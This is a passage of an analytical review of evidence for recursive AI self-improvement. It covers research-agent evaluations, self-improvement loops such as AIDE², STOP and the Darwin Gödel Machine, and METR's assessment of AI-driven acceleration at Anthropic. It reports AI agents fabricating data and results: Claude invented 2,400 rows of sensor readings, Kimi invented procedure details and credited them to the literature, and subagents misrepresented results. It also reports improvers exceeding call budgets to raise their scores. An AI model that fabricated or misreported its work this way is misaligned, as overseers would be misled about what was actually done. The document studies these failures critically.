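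Lee and colleagues also report that the model became a better evaluator, citing a rise in its agreement with the outside judges from 73 to 93 percent. The model never saw their verdicts, so it could not have copied them. But two judges can agree more often because both have become more accurate or because they share more biases. Human grades on some of the same work would help distinguish these explanations.

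### AI reviews of AI research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares a system's assessment of its own research with experts' assessments of it. In a "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and its graders have spent months on the same question.

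They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One examined how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other how a model for tabular data can detect that its inputs have changed. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The experts rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They found the initial ideas reasonable and the engineering competent, but said the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions went far beyond the evidence. For example, after a few signals failed to detect changed inputs, one agent concluded that no such signal could work.

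The agents' own reviews mostly rated the papers "Weak Reject" and never recommended acceptance. These reviews were more generous than the experts' but identified many of the same faults. A review of the tabular paper objected that six hand-designed statistics could not rule out every possible method. The agents responded to such criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they needed a new approach. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

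Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. This result therefore doesn't establish that models can already recognize good research better than they can produce it.

The sample is tiny, with two questions and five runs. The experts reviewed only the papers from the two main runs. They were coauthors of the study, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the failures, but several stronger models have appeared since.

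Other studies have larger samples but less detailed reviewing. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents wrote 117 papers on 13 computer-science topics in a setup called ResearchArena. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the same score as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, another leading conference. AI reviewers then examined the papers together with the agents' working files, and people did a final review. None of the papers met the standard for acceptance at a top conference.

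These findings are compatible, since top conferences reject most submissions. The wider review also covers things that a reader of the manuscript cannot check. For example, if a paper reports an average over five runs but its folder contains the output of only one, the manuscript may look sound, but someone who opens the folder can find the discrepancy in minutes.

### Agents' reports of their own results

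A loop that relies on an agent's account of an experiment needs that account to be true. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that such accounts are often false. When the developers of MLR-Bench inspected results from coding agents, about 80 percent of cases contained invented or invalid results. Another study recorded 114 integrity failures, mostly claims of work the agents had never done or numbers that contradicted the agents' own records.

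*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested this behavior with 33 research tasks that an agent could not honestly complete as instructed, for example because a data file was empty or a required service was unavailable. The correct response was to report the problem. Human annotators examined the reports and working records from 231 runs across seven models.

The headline "problem rate" of 34.2 percent combines two categories. The annotators found outright misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6 percent. In the other problem runs, the work was incomplete or methodologically poor but not dishonest. Misconduct varied widely by model, from one case in 33 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 12 for Kimi. Because every task was a trap, neither percentage is an estimate of how often agents misreport ordinary research.

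In Claude's one case, a file of sensor readings had column headings but no data. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature figures, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist. All seven models invented data when the file was empty, though some disclosed it. Removing the instructions that pressed the agent to finish reduced undisclosed fabrication from 20.6 to 3.2 percent, but the models invented data just as often.

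An agent's explanation of its work can be as unreliable as its results. When asked to turn incomplete laboratory notes into a procedure, Kimi added a centrifuge speed and a solvent that were not in the notes, and attributed them to a comparison with the literature. A reviewer who read only the finished procedure would have found a plausible source for both details, but comparing it with the original notes would have shown that Kimi had invented them.

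A second agent's checks can help even when both agents use the same model. In the shadow evaluations, subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the coordinating agent, which had instructions to verify their work, caught all five. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented experiments in the final papers. The coordinator could inspect the files behind each claim rather than rely on how plausible the claim sounded.

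### The limits of human reviewers

Human reviewers are the usual reference for open-ended work, but they often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers but they agree on only half of those, the first committee alone accepts 12.5 percent of all papers and the second alone accepts another 12.5 percent, so they disagree on 25 percent.

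Such randomness makes a single acceptance weak evidence, especially when papers are easy to generate. If each paper had a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance, and could announce it without mentioning the rejections. Conference reviewers also have little time, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues chose expert graders partly to avoid these problems, but this meant using a much smaller sample.

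Human decisions are also a limited reference because reviewers disagree. The Red Queen Gödel Machine selects its paper reviewers by how well they match past accept-or-reject decisions. Those decisions are fixed, so the standard cannot drift, but another committee might have decided many of the cases differently. An evaluator can also match the decisions more closely by learning what human reviewers tend to like, without getting better at recognizing sound research.

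Giving reviewers AI assistance does not necessarily improve their work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) compared teams that checked whether published social-science results could be reproduced. Teams of people using AI assistants did better than AI-led teams, but no better than people working without AI.

Random errors in human verdicts average out as the number of verdicts grows. With expert verdicts on 100 outputs from each of two versions, the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates can be about 7 points, larger than the 6 false points in the earlier example. With 1,000 outputs from each, it is about 2 points. More verdicts from a biased model judge would also reduce its random error, but all 6 false points would remain. More human verdicts would likewise leave the bias in place if the loop has learned to exploit a preference the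 reviewers share, such as a liking for fluent and confident writing.

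## What a claim of self-improvement must show

Even with a perfect grader, comparing scores from before and after a loop can show only that the final system is better than the initial one. It cannot show whether the gains built up over many rounds, whether the loop would produce them again, or whether the system became better at improving itself. People who call a system self-improving often mean one of these stronger claims, so in their census Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

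### Five claims and their evidence

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better system | The final system outperforms the initial one | An audit of both on held-out tasks, with equal budgets and a grader that doesn't share the development judge's errors |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | An audit of the version kept after each round, always on the same tasks |
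| Repeatability | The loop produces gains again when rerun from the same start | Audits of two or more independent runs of the whole loop, with the variation between them |
| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A same-start comparison on equal budgets, with an audit of the successors |
| Compounding | The improver's gains themselves grow | Repeated same-start comparisons over a stated period, with the total cost |

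Suppose a loop starts with a coding agent that passes 40 percent of a set of held-out tasks and ends with one that passes 55 percent. This is good evidence of a better system if the tasks weren't used to choose the final agent and the grader doesn't share the biases of the judge used during development. If the tasks were used to choose the agent, the rise could be luck, because picking the agent with the highest score can produce an apparent gain even when none of the changes helped. If the grader shares the judge's biases, it could repeat some of the judge's errors.

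Something other than the loop's method may still explain the gain. A longer search with the original agent, or picking the best of many attempts, might have gained 15 points with the same amount of computation. A developer who attributes the gain to the loop's method has to test such an alternative with equal computation.

We also can't tell from the final score whether gains accumulated, since all 15 points could have come in the first of ten rounds. To show that gains built up over the rounds, the developer has to audit the versions saved along the way, preferably on a schedule fixed in advance.

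Showing that a result is repeatable requires running the whole loop again. Evaluating the final agent several times shows how much its score varies, but not whether the loop would find such an agent a second time. Even two successful runs are weak evidence, because a loop that succeeds only 22 percent of the time will succeed twice in a row about 5 percent of the time.

Compounding is the hardest claim to support. Suppose four successive improvers are each applied to the same starting system, and the second gains 1 point more than the first, the third 2 points more than the second, and the fourth 4 points more than the third. This would be evidence of compounding over that period, unless each improver also took twice as many resources to produce as the one before. Accelerating scores within a single run are not enough, because the system may have become easier to improve.

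A study needs evidence only for the claims it makes, and one claim can be true when another is false. For example, a loop can end with a better system on every run even if some rounds make the system worse. A loop can also reliably produce better systems and build up gains over many rounds while its improver never changes.

### Why a better system does not show a better improver

AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, shows how much a loop can achieve with a fixed improver. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two nested loops. An inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target, within a fixed dollar budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, and the loop keeps a rewrite if the new inner agent scores higher on private data than any earlier version. In eight days, the outer agent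 proposed 99 rewrites. The loop kept seven, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The outer agent, which Weco's engineers had developed over two years, stayed the same throughout.

The seven accepted rewrites are weak evidence by themselves. If all 99 proposals had been useless, the loop would still have accepted about four on average, and seven or more in about one run in nine. The chance is lower in practice because proposals that crashed received no score. Two other full runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent had also patched a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed, so part of its higher score may come from that repair.

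The evidence that the system improved comes from four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the run. The final agent did better than the initial one on all four, and matched or beat the human-engineered agent. One of the benchmarks tested weather forecasting, which was not among the tasks that guided the loop. It is less clear that the improvements accumulated, because the agent from step 47 outscored the final one on two of the benchmarks. The later rewrites seem to have helped on some kinds of work and hurt on others.

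When an improver changes during a run, the system it is working on usually changes too. Chen and colleagues describe two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver can raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. This can happen if, for example, A cannot solve the tasks, while B solves most of them but prints its answers in a format that the tests reject. If an earlier improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one can produce a larger gain even if it is no better at improving systems.

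| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | **0.1 (observed)** | 0.1 |
| Starting from B | 0.8 | **0.8 (observed)** |

The two improvers are equally good, and the recorded gains of 0.1 and then 0.8 differ only because the improvers started with different systems. But the record would be the same if the later improver were eight times as good, always gaining 0.8 where the earlier one always gained 0.1. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to fill in one of the other two cells by running one improver on the other's starting system.

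Rerunning the loop would not do this if A always comes with the earlier improver and B with the later one, because every run would fill in the same two cells. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of runs, as long as the system's state completely determines which improver acts on it. Real loops may not meet this condition exactly, since chance can bring different improvers to the same state, but a loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted edits comes close.

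The confusion can also hide progress. ECG-RSI's gains on outside benchmarks had almost vanished by its third round. Its improver may have become worse, or it may have become better while the remaining errors became much harder to fix.

### Same-start comparisons

A same-start comparison fills in the missing cells directly:

1. Save a complete copy of one system, including its code, weights and stored notes.
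2. Give an identical copy to the earlier improver and another to the later one, with the same budget.
3. Audit the two resulting systems on tasks that neither improver has used.
4. Repeat this with several runs per improver, because a single run of each may differ by luck.

The result of comparing two improvers applies only to the system they both started from. An improver that is better at repairing a weak agent may be worse at refining a strong one, so researchers making a general claim need to average results over several starting systems they named beforehand.

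The copies have to be identical, and equal scores don't guarantee that they are. Chen and colleagues excluded a comparison in SwarmRSI, a system of scientific agents, because one side had inherited research notes that contained parts of solutions. The notes gave that side a head start, so a better result could not be attributed to its improver alone.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, built a loop called MetaRSI. One part of its improver generates training data, another edits the prompts and tools around the model, and a third trains the model's weights. A scheduler decides their order and rewrites the policy each uses to propose changes. A further level revises the scheduler after each cycle. The same model fills every role, so the gains can't be explained by help from a stronger model.

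The researchers compared the original improver with the updated one by running each on its own copy of one released system, with the same budget and with test data hidden from both. According to the census, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. This is the right kind of evidence for a better improver, and the 2.3-point advantage is nearly half of the original improver's gain. But the comparison covers only one starting system, and the tasks were programming and science questions with definite answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues argue that self-improvement must eventually extend to fields where argument or measurement settles what is correct, and the comparison does not test that.

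An older experiment shows that the outcome can depend on the language model. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program that prompts a model for improved versions of some code and returns the best one. They then had the program improve its own code. The main task was to write code that learns a hidden rule from examples, some mislabeled. Each successive version of the program started from the same initial solution, and the researchers tested the results on 50 new instances.

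With GPT-4, the average result over five runs improved during the first three rounds. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it got worse. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3 percent. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. In some runs it produced an improver that simply returned the original code, which made further progress impossible.

Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better GPT-4 improvers and tried it on five new tasks.

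| New task | Solutions from the original improver | Solutions from the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT, a logic problem | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut, which divides a network in two | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The original task without mislabeled examples | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The researchers chose this improver for its results on the original task, so it may not be typical of what the loop produces. But they did not use the new tasks to choose it, so luck on the original task would not have raised its scores on the new ones. It therefore seems to have been better at improving programs. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at improving programs without getting better at improving itself, which the five tasks do not test.

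STOP also shows why budgets must be enforced. When the researchers did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, improvers that ignored the limits scored higher, and the loop selected them. Comparing improvers under those conditions would have rewarded them for making more model calls.

Srikanth and colleagues also ran a same-start comparison on AIDE². They put the inner agent from step 47 in the outer role, where it rewrote a copy of itself for 50 steps, while the human-engineered agent did the same with an identical copy. After three runs each, the step-47 agent had reached an average score of 0.780 and the human-engineered agent 0.782. The step-47 agent may be faster, since it got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-engineered agent. With so few runs, the researchers call the result inconclusive.

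That reading is right, but it does not mean that the two are equally good improvers. Both final scores are the highest of many noisy scores on the tasks that guided the search, so even a clear difference would have needed an audit on other tasks. The choice of starting agent may also have made a difference harder to find. The original run had ended at 0.778, and if scores near 0.78 are close to the maximum these tasks allow, neither improver had much room to outperform the other. A difference might show with a weaker starting agent.

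### The Darwin Gödel Machine's frozen improver

A more common design runs the entire loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with one that cannot. The best-known example is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It keeps an archive of coding agents. In each of 80 iterations, an agent from the archive examines its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

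The best agent's success rate rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on problems from SWE-bench Verified. In a separate run on Polyglot, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. In the frozen version, the original agent made all the modifications. The agents in that version improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The version in which the modifying agent also changed did better on both benchmarks.

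This is evidence that letting the improver change helped over those runs. It does not isolate the improvers' ability, because after a few iterations the two versions of the loop were modifying different agents. Suppose the changing version happened to find a useful editing tool early, and agents with this tool were easier to improve. It would then have stayed ahead even if its later improvers were no better than the original. The census also found no audited reruns of the Darwin Gödel Machine, so one lucky discovery could have had a large effect.

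Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. This is plausible but does not always hold. Chen and colleagues cite later work on similar agents where an agent's benchmark score sometimes poorly predicted how well its descendants performed. Researchers could test the assumption by having the original agent and the best later one each modify a copy of the original agent, then comparing the results.

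*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to agents that can also rewrite the procedure for making modifications. It too includes a version that keeps the initial modifying agent for the whole run, which the paper presents as a test of whether the gains come from improvements in the self-improvement process or only from ordinary task optimization. A difference between the versions suggests that the changing process matters, but it does not show how much a later modifying agent would gain over an earlier one from the same start. In another experiment, the improver moved to a new setting together with the agent that solves the tasks, so Chen and colleagues did not count that as a same-start comparison either.

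The frozen version is still the better test for some decisions, such as whether to let the improver change during the next run. A developer making that decision cares about the result of the whole run, including any lucky discoveries that a changing improver makes more likely. A same-start comparison could show that the latest improver is better without showing whether producing it was worthwhile.

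### What 90 studies reported

To find out how often researchers report such evidence, Chen and colleagues searched the arXiv preprint server for papers whose title or abstract mentioned recursive self-improvement. They found 173 papers posted up to 17 October 2026. After reading 124 in full, they kept the 114 that ran a loop, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement. Of these, 90 described their own systems as recursively self-improving. They kept studies whose loops had failed. For each study, an AI assistant proposed codes for 30 features and cited supporting passages.

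| Claim | Evidence | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Better system | Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Accumulation | Audits across rounds or checkpoints | 27 of the 45 that made the claim (60%) |
| Repeatability | Two or more audited reruns of the loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Better improver | Same-start comparison on equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that made the claim (15%) |

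Of the 90 studies, 81 reported some kind of evaluation beyond the tasks that guided the loop. But 14 of them also used the evaluation tasks to make choices, such as which version to report. In another 5, only part of the main result came from held-out tasks, and 8 did not say how the two sets of tasks were related. Most studies compared their loop with some alternative, but only 33 gave the alternative an equal budget.

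Among the 26 papers that claimed a better improver, the main problem was the choice of comparison. Twenty-three reported a comparison related to the claim, and the proposed method came out ahead in 22 of them. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one. Three used the same starting point but did not state that the budgets were equal. Nine did something else, such as freezing the evaluator or testing a different method. More experiments of these kinds would not show whether the later improver was better.

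Three of the four matched same-start comparisons favored the later improver: MetaRSI, Sivia (a system that learns to draw) and MASS. The clearest gains in MASS were in scores from model judges. In the fourth comparison, STOP, the result depended on the model. AIDE² is not among the four because its developers did not claim a better improver.

The census did not count evidence for compounding. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that, in limited settings, some systems have improved how they produce later updates. They do not find that existing studies establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. Their survey is separate from the similarly titled one by Chen, Wang and Qu.

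Some of the census figures are less reliable than they look. A human coder coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the AI assistant's codes, and the two disagreed on 177 of 900 items. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from the human, checked each disagreement against the paper and sided with the human on 174. The assistant was therefore wrong on about a fifth of the items, and no human has individually checked most of its codes for the other studies.

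The errors seem to have made the evidence look stronger than it was. The corrected sample contains 22 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving. Ten of these (45 percent) tested on tasks that were not used for selection, and three (14 percent) audited two or more reruns. The true share of studies with properly separated tests may therefore be well below 60 percent. With so few studies, neither sample figure is precise, but in both sets of figures audited reruns are much rarer than tests of the final system.

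The count of same-start comparisons is more reliable because an independent coder examined every study that claimed a better improver. The count still depends on how strictly one defines the same start. Both sets of codes originally counted the SwarmRSI comparison, and including it would make the total five of 26.

These figures describe what papers reported, so a team that reran its loop but didn't mention it would count as having no reruns. The search also missed work that does not use the phrase, and most of the papers it found were months old. As a check, Chen and colleagues coded 20 established works on self-improvement, 18 of which were not in their search results. Audited reruns were about as rare in these works, at 25 percent. Eight of the works claimed a better improver, but only STOP, which was already in the search results, had a matched same-start comparison.

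### Zhou's self-play judged by the five claims

A developer who had seen only the rising pass rate in Zhou's self-play experiment might have made any of the five claims.

The claim that the system improved fails, because Zhou's audit with held-out questions and an answer key found no rise in accuracy. With 1,319 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the audit would very probably have detected a real gain of more than about 3 points. This result applies to the setting Zhou tested, where even a perfect grader could have produced little improvement. Testing whether self-grading can ever produce a better system would require a task with more room for improvement.

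The evidence on whether improvements accumulate is weaker but points the same way. Accuracy also stayed about level over the longer training, but Zhou measured this on only 128 questions. The chance error on that many questions is about 3.5 points, so Zhou could have missed a slow improvement. Auditing the model on all 1,319 questions after each round would detect smaller improvements.

Zhou reran the loop and audited the results, which most studies in the census did not do. In the reruns, the pass rate again rose without a rise in accuracy. The reruns therefore support a claim about inflation in this model, but they give less reason to expect inflation in other models, since the results with Gemma were mixed.

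These results do not test whether the loop produced a better improver. Zhou's training method stayed the same, but the model's own verdicts also determine what it learns from, and these could become better or worse as the model changes. The convergence of its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers does not show that the model had become a worse judge, because the answers had changed too. As in the example of A and B, the earlier and later measurements come from different starting points.

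A same-start comparison would give two copies of the original model equal training on one fixed set of its answers. The original model would grade the answers for one copy, and the model from the end of self-play would grade them for the other. Scoring both copies against the answer key would then show which had learned more. A difference would establish that one model's verdicts were better for training the original model, but not that they would help a stronger one.

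To show that improvement compounds, researchers would have to repeat this comparison with the judges from several successive rounds and find that each judge's advantage was larger than the previous one's. Doing so would be of little use until at least one later judge had beaten the original.

### When reruns cost too much

A serious objection to these standards is that hardly anyone has the resources to meet them. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. Srikanth and colleagues say that firmer conclusions about AIDE² as an improver would be "prohibitively costly". Their comparison consisted of six runs of 50 steps, which amount to about 24 days of continuous running at the original run's pace.

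Six runs can detect only a large difference. If one improver's advantage is about as large as the typical variation between runs, an experiment needs about 16 runs of each improver to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. For AIDE², this would take about 128 days if the runs took place one after another. Doing them at the same time would be faster but cost more. An advantage half as large would require four times as many runs.

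Under the reporting standard that Chen and colleagues propose, developers who can't pay for reruns can limit their claim to a single run. For AIDE², the claim would be that an eight-day run produced an agent that matched or beat a human-engineered one on four benchmarks that had not guided the search. The existing evidence supports this well, and the result is substantial.

A narrower claim is enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to use the final agent only needs to know that it is better than the alternatives. A team deciding whether to pay for another run needs to know how often the loop succeeds. A forecast that AI progress will accelerate because systems are improving themselves depends on the systems getting better at making improvements, and probably on those gains compounding. The high cost of testing these claims is a good reason for not having tested them, but it does not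 make them more likely to be true.

Experiments that use less compute can provide part of the missing evidence. STOP used small programs that run quickly, which made 25 runs with a weaker model practical. Its results may not carry over to agents that work for days, but they could show which improvers are worth testing with more compute. A same-start comparison that stops after a few steps would also show which improver makes faster initial progress, though the slower one might still do better in a longer run.

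## Developers' claims that AI is speeding up their own research

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, and they report how well this is going in figures that outsiders mostly can't check. These figures measure four different things:

1. the share of a company's code that AI writes
2. output per engineer, meaning how much work one person finishes in a given time
3. research progress per year, meaning how fast the company's models improve
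4. the part of that progress that AI causes

One of these quantities can be large while the next is small. If AI writes all of the engineers' code but they spend the time saved waiting for reviews, output per engineer doesn't change. If output doubles but most experiments have to wait for computing power, research progress may hardly speed up. And if progress does speed up, it may be because the company hired more people. Only the fourth quantity bears on whether AI has become better at improving AI or whether its gains compound.

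### Code and output at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

These figures show that line counts are a loose measure of work. If engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80 percent of it, the other 20 percent would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire daily total in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to write more by hand while delegating most of their coding. Anthropic explains that its method misses some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes code that other software generates automatically.

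Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Writing code is also only part of the job. If AI makes an engineer eight times as fast at writing code but no faster at deciding what to build, the value of a day's work rises less than eightfold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, applied several standard economic models to this problem. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. But Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

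In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers are known to overestimate such gains. METR's May 2026 review found that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

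Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model graded which sessions had succeeded, so part of the rise could come from work that looked more successful without being so. Staff also corrected Claude or took over from it less and less often during the year. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a model's grading, although people who trust a tool more may also check it less.

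### Felt speed and measured speed

The best-known evidence that developers misjudge these gains is a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects to which they had contributed for years. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. As a group, they expected AI to make them 24 percent faster. It made them take 19 percent longer, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

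They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4 (1.2 × 1.19). With an error of that size, a true gain of 2.8 times would be reported as 4. Anthropic's people and tools are different, so there is no particular reason to expect the same error there, but the trial shows that people can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. The trial measured output per engineer, and its random assignment of tasks made it possible to attribute the difference to AI.

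METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In its February 2026 update, METR reported that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure the time spent on each task when a developer ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but considers the new data unreliable. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) warns against posts that cited the update as evidence of an 18 percent productivity boost.

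Survey results also depend on whether respondents are estimating speed or value. In METR's survey of May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the AI tools that had slowed developers down in the trial. The survey and the trial involved different people and different questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but the respondents' recollections may well have been too favorable.

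### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on research progress at an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic invited METR to conduct the assessment. METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions.

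METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from August to October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), by the blogger Zvi, quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staffing data and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they did not try the unreleased models themselves.

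Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

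Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord reached the same number another way. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Newer unreleased models make a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump, but Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it is.

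METR's conclusion also rests on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, and McCandlish adds that they are commercially sensitive. According to Rodriguez, the redacted evidence made METR take the twofold estimate more seriously, but readers have to take METR's word for this. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for audits, METR would score well for its independence from Anthropic. But the evidence would score at most 1 out of 3, because Anthropic supplied the records and could have altered them unnoticed, though nothing suggests that it did.

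### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Brinsa describes this as METR's subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

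The 80 percent refers to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, AI would account for 0.8 out of 2, or 40 percent, of current progress. If the pace rose only to 1.4, AI would account for about 23 percent.

The public evidence for the estimate is thin. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, in which staff voted with emoji, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using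 AI to speed up its own development?*

A twelvefold gain per person is compatible with a twofold gain in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then

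speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labor × speed-up in experiment compute)

Without extra computing power for experiments, labor has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labor has to speed up about ten times and notes that this is close to what the staff reported. The agreement only weakly supports either figure, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and METR considers the polls very loose evidence.

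Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about computing power. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing their ideas. This research compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as the cause. When Tadepalli accounts for its contribution, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 percent. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labor and compute both rise fourfold, progress becomes four times as fast. The increase in labor alone would make it 2.1 times as fast, and the increase in compute alone 1.9 times.

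How much of that to credit to AI depends on whether Anthropic would have added the compute anyway. If it added the compute only because AI had given researchers more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither gain. To measure AI's contribution directly, a company would have to run comparable research projects with and without its latest models, on equal budgets. METR's experience with its second developer trial suggests that researchers willing to work without the models would be hard to find.

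### A threshold close to the estimate

Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed matters under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. The policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then.

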